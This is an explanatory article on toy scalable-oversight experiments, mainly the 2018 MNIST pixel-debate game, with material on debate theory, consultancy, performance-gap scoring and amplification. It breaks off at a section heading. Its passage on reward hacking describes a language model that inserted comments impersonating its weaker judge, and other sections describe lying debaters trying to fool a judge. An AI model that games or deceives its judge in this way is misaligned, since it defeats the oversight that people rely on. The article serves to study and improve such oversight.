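# Toy alignment problems that replace the human with a weak model: the MNIST debate task and its successors

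## Why researchers let a weak model play the human supervisor

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most current methods rely on people judging a system's outputs, and nobody can yet measure how well this will work once systems are far more capable than their judges. Researchers therefore build small test problems in which a weak model or a simple program takes the human's place and judges or trains a stronger system. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often the setup reaches them.

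In the first well-known problem of this kind, from 2018, three researchers at OpenAI had two agents argue over an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The agents revealed one pixel at a time to a classifier that saw almost nothing else. Later versions replace the pixels with science-fiction stories or competition mathematics, and the classifier with a language model, but keep the setup and much of the vocabulary.

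### Where training on human judgement breaks

Companies usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to behave as an assistant. People score or rank the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The assistant then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base this approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, even though few people could work out the motor commands for one.

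People cannot reliably judge some of the outputs a model might produce. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its user cannot reliably tell whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run. Leike and colleagues add the examples of machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late. People can still rate such outputs, and the model will still learn from the ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

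Researchers speak of *reward hacking* when a system raises its measured reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clean example from Atari games. The experimenters took a fully trained reward model, froze it so that it could learn nothing more, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. Language models find tricks of their own. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker model, and it took to inserting comments that impersonated the judge. (Some authors also count tampering with the machinery that computes the reward. The toy problems are about the judge's mistakes.)

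*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a supervisor oversee systems more capable than itself. Debate is one such method, and the 2018 pixel game was the first experiment to test it.

### A weak supervisor, a strong system and an answer key

A direct test of scalable oversight needs a system well beyond human ability and an independent way to tell when it is right. No such system existed in 2018. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei noted that existing systems were mostly weaker than humans, so they gave the agents information that the judge could not see and limited how much of it could reach the judge during the game. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". OpenAI's companion post for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), explains that the full image stands for information beyond human scale and each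 revealed pixel stands for one point made in a conversation.

Better models have since eased that difficulty, but they do little for the other one. If nobody can judge an output, nobody can write an answer key to score the test. Using a weak model in place of the human avoids this problem, because a task can be too hard for the weak model but still easy for the experimenter to mark.

The experiments share a design with three parts. The *weak supervisor* is the model or program that replaces the human, and its verdicts or labels guide everything else. It is called a *judge* when it gives a verdict after seeing evidence or arguments that stronger agents chose. The *strong system* knows more or can do more than the supervisor. The *ground truth* is the set of correct answers, which the experimenter uses for scoring but withholds from the method under test. Kenton and colleagues explain that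 the answers are withheld because the hard cases are those with no correct answers to train on, and where such answers exist, one would simply train on them. They chose mathematics because a program can check the final answer afterwards.

This rule is hard to keep. Burns and colleagues use ground truth for scientific and evaluation purposes, and they acknowledge that they scored their methods against it many times while improving them. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. Researchers also tend to use ground truth to create the supervisor. Burns and colleagues train small models on correct labels, and the 2018 classifier learned from labelled digits. This seems a fair substitute for a human judge's education, provided that the strong system learns only from the supervisor's verdicts.

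Burns and colleagues point out that using a weak model as the supervisor works with any pair of models and a wide range of tasks, and that it gives fast results because it needs no human participants. But these experiments differ from the real situation they stand in for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges as limitations that it used no human judges and no AI that was superhuman across the board.

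### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define debate as a game between two agents and a judge, in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

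"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of argument, in which each agent attacks what it thinks is the other's weakest point, rather than surveying every destination and consideration. An agent that abandons its argument for a new one ("no, Hawaii!") should lose, because switching concedes that the earlier objection was sound.

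The central claim of "AI safety via debate" is that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. Where the claim holds, the hope is that in the game's equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The rules don't require either agent to defend a falsehood, and both may argue for the same answer. The 2018 experiment nevertheless made one agent honest and the other a liar, on the reasoning that if the honest agent beats every liar, an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

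Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train agents, rather than as a procedure in which a human judges an argument every time a question comes up. The agents improve by self-play, as programs for Go and chess had done, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, one can stop at step 2 and take the answer without an argument. The threat of an opponent during training is supposed to have shaped what the agent says when no opponent is present. Many later experiments skip the training and have ready-made models argue, then measure whether the judge's verdicts get better, which tests the proposal only indirectly.

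### Consultancy, the game without an opponent

To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, an experimenter has to remove the opponent and change as little else as possible. Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy* for this purpose. A single expert tries to convince the judge of one answer, and the judge can ask questions. In their version, the judge chooses between two answers and the consultant defends one picked at random, which is the wrong one half the time. They also doubled the consultant's length limits to match the amount of argument in each round of a debate.

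Researchers meant consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one unreliable expert. Consultancy explicitly assigns the expert to be dishonest half the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF may be right much more often than that. The arrangement is also common in ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation with the structure of a consultancy.

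*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that forcing the consultant to lie half the time can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant must defend answers it would never have endorsed. The paper favors *open* consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested open versions of both consultancy and debate. Weak judges did slightly better with a consultant than with a debate when the strong model had chosen the right answer, and much worse when it had chosen the wrong one. How debate compares with consultancy therefore depends a good deal on how often the consultant is wrong, so fixing that rate at one half partly determines the result.

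### Why an opponent should help

The theoretical argument for debate borrows from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. To analyze what a limited judge can supervise, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The agents have no limit on computing time.

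Without an agent's help, the human H can only answer a question q directly, as H(q). The problems H can solve this way form the class P. "AI Safety via Debate" likens this to supervised learning, where a system copies answers its supervisor can already give.

Now let one agent supply a piece of evidence x, which H checks. The answer to q is yes if

∃x. H(q, x)

or in words, "there is an x that H accepts". These problems form the class NP. One of them, which Leike and colleagues use as an illustration, asks whether some round trip through a network visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick. A single agent trained on a judge's approval is in this position, and so is a consultant. It can do things that the judge cannot, as long as the judge can recognise success on sight.

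Many questions do not have that shape. "Is this the best opening move?" means that the move holds up against *every* reply, and an agent that names the move cannot show this by pointing to any one thing. Listing all the replies might take longer than the age of the universe. But an opponent who wants to win will go looking for the reply that refutes the move, and one refutation is enough. If a strong opponent finds none, the judge has reason to think that none exists. In symbols, the answer is yes if

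∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

which reads "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts". Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and H looks only at the pair. Bob's self-interest does the work of the words "for every". The holiday example has the same form: a judge who can compare any two destinations can identify the best of thousands, because Alice loses whenever Bob is able to name a better one.

Each further exchange adds another pair of quantifiers and, as far as anyone knows, lets the same judge settle a larger class of problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, the set of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Finding perfect play in any game of polynomial length is one such problem. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which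 optimal debate gives the right answer.

### Counting primes by argument

One example is counting the primes up to some large number. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but there may be far too many numbers to test them all, whereas debate requires testing only one.

There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, she must say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to seven. Since the true total is six, at least one figure must be false. Bob points to a false one and Alice has to split that half in the same way, so her false claim covers a smaller range each time.

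| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | True split | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | neither is | 9 |

The judge tests 9, finds that it equals 3 × 3, and awards the game to Bob. Alice could have counted a different non-prime as the extra prime, but four halvings can always reach it. If she had said six and split the count honestly, all her figures would have been true, and Bob would have lost wherever he pointed.

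Doubling the range adds one round to the debate. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, the debate takes a hundred rounds and still ends in a single primality test. The best counting algorithm that "AI safety via debate" cites would need about 2⁵⁰ steps, or roughly a quadrillion.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their cross-examination technique, Alice writes out every intermediate step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation made of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates. They prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

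### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues call these arguments only analogies. The arguments rest on strong assumptions: perfect players, a judge that never errs, and unlimited computing time for the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that the original definition limits the judge's running time but not the debaters'. With real limits, a dishonest debater may be able to easily construct an argument whose flaw the honest one cannot feasibly find. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a protocol in which, under certain stability assumptions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

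A more basic complaint is that the theorem describes a game, while the proposal is a training method. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In its model, the debaters start out knowing only a set of rules that contains the judge's rule. They face a new question each round and see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. Some problems in this model are impossible to learn when the debaters oppose each other, but can be learned with a constant number of mistakes when they cooperate. A judge who is wrong in a small share of rounds can also cause the learner to be wrong in a much larger share. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that can be learned with d mistakes if the judge is faultless, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional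 to d times k.

The experiments also limit the judge differently from the theorem that inspired them. H lacks computing time, whereas the MNIST classifier lacks pixels, which no amount of extra computing would restore. An opponent may well help a judge who lacks information, but that would not yet be evidence that debate extends what a judge can decide from P to PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues suspect that an AI's advantage over people will lie less in raw computation than in having learned facts about the world that people have not. If so, the experiments might model that advantage better than the theorem does.

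### Scoring: the performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy says little about whether a method of oversight works, since 75% is impressive on some tasks and poor on others. Many of these experiments therefore report the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which places a result between two reference scores:

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the result is 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 when a method gains nothing over the floor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling.

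Burns and colleagues, who introduced PGR for this setting, take the weak supervisor's own performance as the floor and that of a strong model trained on the ground truth as the ceiling. Wen, Qiu and colleagues do the same in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Other papers use a different floor, which changes the score. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap in their mathematics experiment. Their floor is 72.63%, the best accuracy the strong model reached when it trained against the same judge with no opponent. Debate reached 74.74%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.30%, so the PGR is 2.11/4.67, or 0.45. The judge alone got 66.70%. With that as the floor, as in Burns and colleagues, debate would score 0.76 and training without an opponent would score 0.56.

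The first figure measures what the opponent added, and the second measures how far the whole arrangement outperformed its supervisor. Both are reasonable to want, but a reader learns nothing by comparing 0.45 from one paper with 0.76 from another. A narrow gap between floor and ceiling also magnifies noise. When they are 4.67 points apart, one point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.21. Kenton and colleagues give a 95% interval for debate's peak accuracy, and at its lower end, 73.69%, the PGR is 0.23.

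Studies can also differ in which score they compare. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters argue about a story that the judge cannot read. The paper uses two baselines, a naive judge who sees only the question and the possible answers, and an expert judge who reads the whole text. With language models as judges, the naive judge scored 48%, the expert judge 92.5%, and the judge in the debate 75.6%, which would give a PGR of 0.62. But this PGR would be based on the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, whereas Burns and colleagues measure the strong model's performance after training.

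## The MNIST debate task, step by step

The 2018 experiment trains only the judge and scores its verdicts. The debaters are search programs that compute their moves separately for each image. The task is therefore small enough to rebuild from the settings that Irving and colleagues give, although a reader would have to fill one gap in the search rule.

### The images and the judge

MNIST consists of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, according to the tutorial *TensorFlow Layers*. The digits are white on black. A pixel with the value zero is background, and a nonzero pixel belongs to a pen stroke.

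The judge is a convolutional network, an image classifier that slides small filters across a picture to detect local shapes. Irving and colleagues took its design from a beginner's tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The tutorial's code, *cnn_mnist.py* (2016), has a layer of 32 filters and then a layer of 64. Each filter is five pixels square, and each layer is followed by a step that halves the picture's width and height. The network ends with a layer of 1,024 units and a layer of ten outputs, one per digit. At each training step, the code switches off a random 40% of the 1,024 units to discourage the network from memorising its examples.

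Irving and colleagues changed only the input. Instead of the full image, the network receives two grids of 28 by 28 numbers. The first has a 1 at each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The second has the brightness of each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Players may only reveal nonzero pixels, so the second grid already shows which pixels they have revealed, and the first adds little. The first grid would matter if players could reveal black pixels, because the second would have a 0 for both revealed black pixels and hidden ones.

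The experimenters trained the judge to name the digit from six random nonzero pixels, drawn anew each time a training image came up. Training ran for 30,000 batches of 128 images, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They trained a second judge on four pixels for 50,000 batches. Given random pixels, the six-pixel judge names the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

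These networks are weak only because they see so little of each image. Each has about 3.3 million weights. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes the judge as a classifier "trained to do a bad job at MNIST" but says it was trained to convergence, so more training would not have helped.

From then on the experimenters used a *frozen judge*, meaning one that does not update while the agents optimise against it. They considered training the judge and the agents together to be a particularly bad test of debate, since it would require the true label during the game, and debate is supposed to work without one. (A 2026 rebuild of the task takes the opposite view and trains the judge on debates.)

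### The rules of one game

1. Both players see a test image. One must argue for the true digit and the other for a wrong one.
2. Each player names its digit and cannot change it afterwards. This rule is called *precommitment*.
3. The players take turns revealing one nonzero pixel to the judge, up to a total of six (or four).
4. The judge computes a score for each of the ten digits from the revealed pixels. The player whose digit has the higher score wins.

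The scores are *logits*, the raw numbers that a classifier's last layer produces before anything converts them into probabilities. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get the probability of digit i from the logits z₀ to z₉, one computes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉))

The denominator is the same for every digit, so the difference between two digits' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for 5 is 2.5 and the logit for 6 is 2.0, the judge's probability for 5 is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times its probability for 6.

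The win rule ignores the other eight logits. If the logit for 3 in the same position were 2.6, the judge would misclassify the image as a 3, but the honest player would still win a debate between 5 and 6. The network never receives the players' claims. The experimenter uses them only at the end, to choose which two of the ten logits to compare.

On OpenAI's website, Irving and colleagues show a game in which Alice claims that a 5 is a 6. In this game, "each pixel is the argument," as Irving said in the 2019 interview. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which make the digit look like a 6. Bob then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s in MNIST have none, and the judge decides it is a 5.

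### How the players choose their pixels

An image with 100 nonzero pixels allows about 94 million different sequences of four reveals and about 860 billion sequences of six. The players can't check them all, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, a method made famous by computer programs for Go. Before each move, the program plays out 10,000 imaginary continuations of the game, called rollouts, and the frozen judge scores the full set of revealed pixels at the end of each one. The program tracks how each move has turned out and spends more of its later rollouts on moves that have done well for the player making them. It then plays the pixel it has tried most often.

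A rule called PUCT decides which pixel to try next within a rollout. It involves the quantity

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the current position (the pixels revealed so far), and a is a pixel the player might reveal next. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from s, and the sum counts all tries from s. Irving and colleagues set c to 1 and P to 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels, which treats all pixels as equally promising at the outset. Go programs train a neural network to supply a better P, but this game is simple enough not to need one. With 100 nonzero pixels and 400 tries so far, U is 0.01 × 20 / 1 = 0.2 for an untried pixel and 0.01 × 20 / 10 = 0.02 for one tried nine times.

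U therefore favours pixels the search has rarely tried. Irving and colleagues write that the search picks the pixel with the highest U, but this can't be the full rule, because U depends only on how often the search has tried each pixel, not on who won. The Go programs that introduced this version of PUCT add U to Q(s, a), the average result of the rollouts that went through a, and pick the move with the highest total. Anyone repeating the experiment should presumably do the same.

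The liar can claim any of nine wrong digits. The experimenters play a separate game for each one, and the liar wins the image if any of the nine lies succeeds. This gives the liar nine chances to get lucky, because the search breaks ties at random and sometimes misses the best move. To reduce this effect, the experimenters play each game three times with different random seeds and average the results. Without the averaging, the honest player's score falls from 88.9% to 87.7% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 83.8% with four.

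The experiment takes more computation than you might expect for such small images. Each image requires 1.62 million rollouts (nine lies × three seeds × six moves × 10,000 rollouts per move), or twice that if each player gets a turn at going first. With both orders, the 10,000 test images require about 32 billion rollouts.

### A four-pixel game with invented numbers

Suppose an image of a 5 has only four nonzero pixels, A, B, C and D, and each player reveals one of them. The table gives invented judge logits for every pair of pixels the players could reveal. The other seven digits have logits too low to matter.

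| Revealed pixels | Logit for 5 (true) | Logit for 6 | Logit for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| A and D | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| B and D | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| C and D | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

The liar has committed to 6, and the honest player moves first. If the honest player reveals B, the liar reveals C and 6 wins by 2.7 to 1.5. If the honest player reveals C or D, the liar reveals the other of the two and 6 wins by 4.3 to 2.0. If the honest player reveals A, the liar's best reply is C, but 5 still wins by 2.5 to 2.0.

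B would have been the better choice against a random reply, because 5 leads 6 by an average of about 1.8 after B and about 1.4 after A across the three possible replies. But the honest player has to choose a pixel that is good enough even against the worst reply.

Suppose the liar commits to 3 instead. Opening with A fails, because the liar can reply with C and 3 wins by 2.6 to 2.5. The honest player should open with D, after which 5 beats 3 by at least 0.9 whatever the liar does. So the honest player can defeat either lie, but needs a different opening for each.

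Without precommitment, the honest player must move first, without knowing which wrong digit the liar will aim for, and the liar wins if the judge gives any wrong digit the top score. Every first move then loses. If the honest player reveals A, the liar reveals C and the judge outputs 3. If the honest player reveals B, the liar reveals C and the judge outputs 6. If the honest player reveals C or D, the liar reveals the other of the two and the judge outputs 6.

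### The results

Irving and colleagues played the real game both ways, with and without precommitment. These are the percentages of test images on which the honest player won:

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Who moves first | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Mean of both orders | 59.7% | 85.2% |
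| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Mean of both orders | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The experiment's best-known figures are mean accuracies with precommitment. Debate raises the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Precommitment improves the honest player's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. With perfect play, it could never hurt the honest player. A strategy that wins without precommitment leaves the true digit with the highest of all ten logits, so it would also win against any single declared lie. The four-pixel example shows that a strategy can win with precommitment but lose without it. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theoretical case for short debates, because once a player has declared what it will argue, the opponent has far fewer possible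 arguments to cover. They also consider the version with precommitment closer to what debate should be, and include the other as a harder test. The holiday debate also uses precommitment.

The player who moves second has an advantage in every version. Irving and colleagues argue that a second player can copy any winning strategy available to the first by ignoring the opponent's latest move. Without precommitment, the honest player gains 17.4 points by moving second with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, the gain is only about three points. The lowest result in the table is 51.0%, for an honest player who moves first against a liar who hasn't precommitted. This is hardly better than showing the judge four random pixels.

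In practice nobody would know which debater was honest, so a designer could not make the honest one go second. Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as having both players move at the same time, playing each debate in both orders, or giving the disadvantaged player a few extra points, as in Go.

### Why 8 and 9 make the best lies

With precommitment and six pixels, the liar wins on 11.1% of images, and most of the successful lies are claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 is especially easy. The judge's errors on random pixels show no such pattern, so the judge isn't simply biased toward 8 and 9.

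The likely cause is the rule that players may only reveal nonzero pixels. Much of a 5 overlaps with an 8, which differs mainly in having extra strokes that close its two loops. In a 5, those places are black. Revealing a black pixel there would rule out the 8, but the honest player can only reveal more of the 5's strokes, many of which fit an 8 just as well. The same problem arises with a 4 and a 9, because the 9 has a stroke across the top where the 4 has a gap.

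Irving and colleagues call this explanation probable, but they did not run the game with black pixels allowed. If they are right, some of the liar's 11.1% comes from the ban on black pixels, which a different version of the game could drop. But people debating in words can also find it hard to prove that something is absent.

### What the comparison measures

The judge scores 59.4% when it picks one digit out of ten on its own. It scores 88.9% in the debate, where it has the easier task of picking one out of two. Given the choice between the right digit and a random wrong one, it would do a good deal better than 59.4% even on random pixels.

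The nine games per image offset much of this. To win an image, the honest player has to beat all nine lies. If the judge assessed all nine on the same six random pixels, the true digit would beat every lie exactly when it had the highest of the ten logits, which happens 59.4% of the time. The two figures are therefore more comparable than they look. The remaining difference is that the honest player can choose new pixels for each lie, while the judge on its own has to rule out all nine wrong digits with a single set.

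The column without precommitment is a cleaner comparison with the baseline, because the judge makes the same ten-way guess in both and only the choice of pixels differs. Debate raises accuracy by 15.0 points with six pixels (from 59.4% to 74.4%) and by 11.5 with four (from 48.2% to 59.7%). The headline gains are 29.5 and 37.0 points, so about half of the six-pixel gain and about a third of the four-pixel gain remain when the scoring rule stays the same.

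Even the cleaner comparison doesn't show that having an opponent helps. Random pixels are a weak baseline, because they are chosen without looking at the image. Irving and colleagues explain the gain by supposing that an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that demonstrate a lie, so a set chosen half honestly and half maliciously beats a random one. On that account, the honest player's pixels help the judge and the liar's pixels undo some of that help, so an honest helper working alone would presumably do better still.

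Debate gives the helper an opponent because nobody can be sure the helper is honest. Testing whether the opponent improves the judge's accuracy would require a comparison with consultancy, where one agent chooses both the digit and the pixels. The 2018 experiment did not include consultancy, though the 2026 rebuild does. The 2018 results therefore show that the judge does better with informed players than with random pixels, but not how much of the improvement depends on the players opposing each other.

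The experimenters used the test images' labels to assign the honest role, so the experiment can measure how often the honest player wins, but not how often an agent would choose to be honest. It therefore yields a judge accuracy but no *selection accuracy*, the share of cases where the strong agent commits to the correct answer. A player free to choose should name the true digit if it beats every lie, but the win rate is still an imperfect substitute for selection accuracy. This is because a lie that beats the truth may lose to another lie, and we can't tell from the results which digits two free players would then name.

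The players chose their moves by searching directly on the test images, with unlimited access to the judge's scores, and were never trained to debate. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling the limit of debaters that never fail to generalise. A trained debater would have to pick pixels for images it had not seen before, and would make mistakes. Training might also favour one side, for instance if lies were easier to learn than rebuttals.

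The liar's search also resembles an attack on the classifier, because the judge learned from pixels drawn at random and now receives pixels the liar picked to fool it. Irving and colleagues state on OpenAI's website that debate does not try to solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network fail. In this game, though, part of the honest player's job is to limit the damage from inputs of roughly that kind.

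Finally, the players can choose misleading pixels but cannot fake them. Irving and colleagues consider this essential to any debate about hidden material, and point out that two players can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Statements in ordinary language aren't guaranteed to be true. In a companion game about photographs of cats and dogs, human players could lie in words but not about the one pixel each could reveal. Leike and colleagues called the MNIST results promising, but asked whether telling the truth would still be easier than lying once statements were no longer easy to check, and whether people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. The MNIST game can't test either, because a pixel is about as easy to check as a statement can be and the judge is not a person.

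### Feature debates

The MNIST game gives a win rate for one dataset and one judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the game into a mathematical model in which one can prove when the truth wins. Kovařík had already used debate to train an image classifier, which the 2018 experiment did not do.

In their model, a *world* is an endless list of features w₁, w₂, w₃, ..., each a number between 0 and 1. For MNIST, the world would be the image and the features its pixels. The correct answer to a question is the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1, so a yes-or-no question has the answer 1 or 0. Both debaters know the world. They state their answers a₁ and a₂ at the same time, then take turns revealing N features each. As in MNIST, they can choose which features to reveal but can't misstate them. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming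 that the opponent would point out any false claim and the judge would check it.

The judge knows how probable each possible world is, but not which one is real. After the 2N reveals, its estimate f̂ is the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probability. The first debater's payoff is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's is the negative of that. In words, a debater gains by being closer than its opponent to the judge's final estimate.

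This judge calculates perfectly, and its only mistake is to treat the revealed features as if they were chosen at random, although the debaters chose them to persuade it. The MNIST judge makes the same mistake because it was trained on random pixels.

Kovařík and Carey prove that debate reaches the true answer whenever that answer depends on no more than N features. An honest debater can then reveal all of them alone, and nothing the opponent adds will change the judge's estimate. If the answer depends on one more feature, the debate can fail completely.

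For example, suppose there are three switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number are on. If all three are on, the correct answer is 1. If each debater can reveal three features, the honest one reveals the three switches, and the judge's estimate becomes 1. Against an opponent who answered ½, the honest debater's payoff is |1 − ½| − |1 − 1| = ½.

Suppose each debater gets only two reveals. The honest debater reveals two switches, and the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The third switch is still as likely to be on as off, and whether the total is odd now depends only on that switch, so the judge's estimate stays at ½. The honest debater's payoff is |½ − ½| − |½ − 1| = −½. The only answer that does well in this game is ½, even though it is never the true answer.

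The switches make both sides equally helpless, but other questions are harder for the honest debater. Suppose the question is whether all the features in a long list equal 1, and the correct answer is yes. The honest debater has to reveal every feature, while the dishonest one only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing something that looks alarming but has an innocent explanation. The honest debater must use a turn to explain it, and enough of these interruptions use up all the turns.

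The model works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, each moving the judge a fixed distance towards yes or no. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence, and who goes first doesn't matter. The distances add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of yes against no, which the difference between two logits also measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten pieces of evidence favour the truth by 1 each, three favour a lie by 2 each, and the judge starts out undecided. All the evidence together comes to 10 − 6 = 4, or odds of about 55 to 1 for the truth. With three reveals each, the judge's total is 3 − 6 = −3, or odds of about 20 to 1 for the lie. The two sides are equal at six reveals each, and the truth leads from the seventh. Short debates therefore favour the side with the few strongest points, even if the other side has more evidence overall.

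Kovařík and Carey also show that, in their model, a debate is probably far from the truth if swapping the order of the debaters changes the payoffs a lot. An experimenter can measure this order effect without knowing the right answers. The MNIST results fit the model. The order effect is 14 to 17 points without precommitment and about three points with it, and win rates are higher with precommitment. Some of the order effect may come from the search instead of the game, because the second player has fewer moves left to look through.

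Kovařík and Carey do not think revealing features captures what makes debate promising. They expect debate to depend on higher-level claims, such as "the brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit a debater to further claims that the opponent can attack. A lie would then have to stay consistent with everything the liar had already said. In the MNIST game, a player makes only one such claim, the digit it names at the start.

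## Choosing what replaces the human: a program, hidden evidence or a smaller model

The MNIST judge is weak because the experimenters hide most of the image from it. Other toy problems use a simple program as the supervisor, or a language model smaller than the one it supervises.

In an *information gap*, the strong system has evidence the supervisor lacks, and the supervisor could answer the question with that evidence. In a *capability gap*, both have the same evidence, but the supervisor still can't work out the answer. People supervising very capable AI would probably face both. Information gaps are much easier to create in an experiment, because the experimenter only has to hide evidence from the supervisor.

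### A program that splits questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) replaced the human with a hand-coded program. Its method, iterated amplification, is meant for tasks that a person can't do or judge as a whole but can break into easier parts. The paper's example is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can reliably judge the designs at a glance, but a person can split the comparison into questions about costs, passengers and risks, then weigh the answers.

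The method has three components:

- **H** is the expert. It breaks a question into subquestions and combines the answers. The proposal has a person in this role, and the experiments have a program.
- **X** is the learner, a neural network that answers H's subquestions. At first its answers are random.
- **H′** is a second network that learns to imitate H, so that the expert doesn't have to work on every training example.

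Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records each subquestion and answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the same final answers directly, without splitting the question.

As X improves, H′ and X can answer harder questions together, which gives X better answers to learn from. X never receives the ground truth for the questions it is learning to answer.

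### Repeating a permutation

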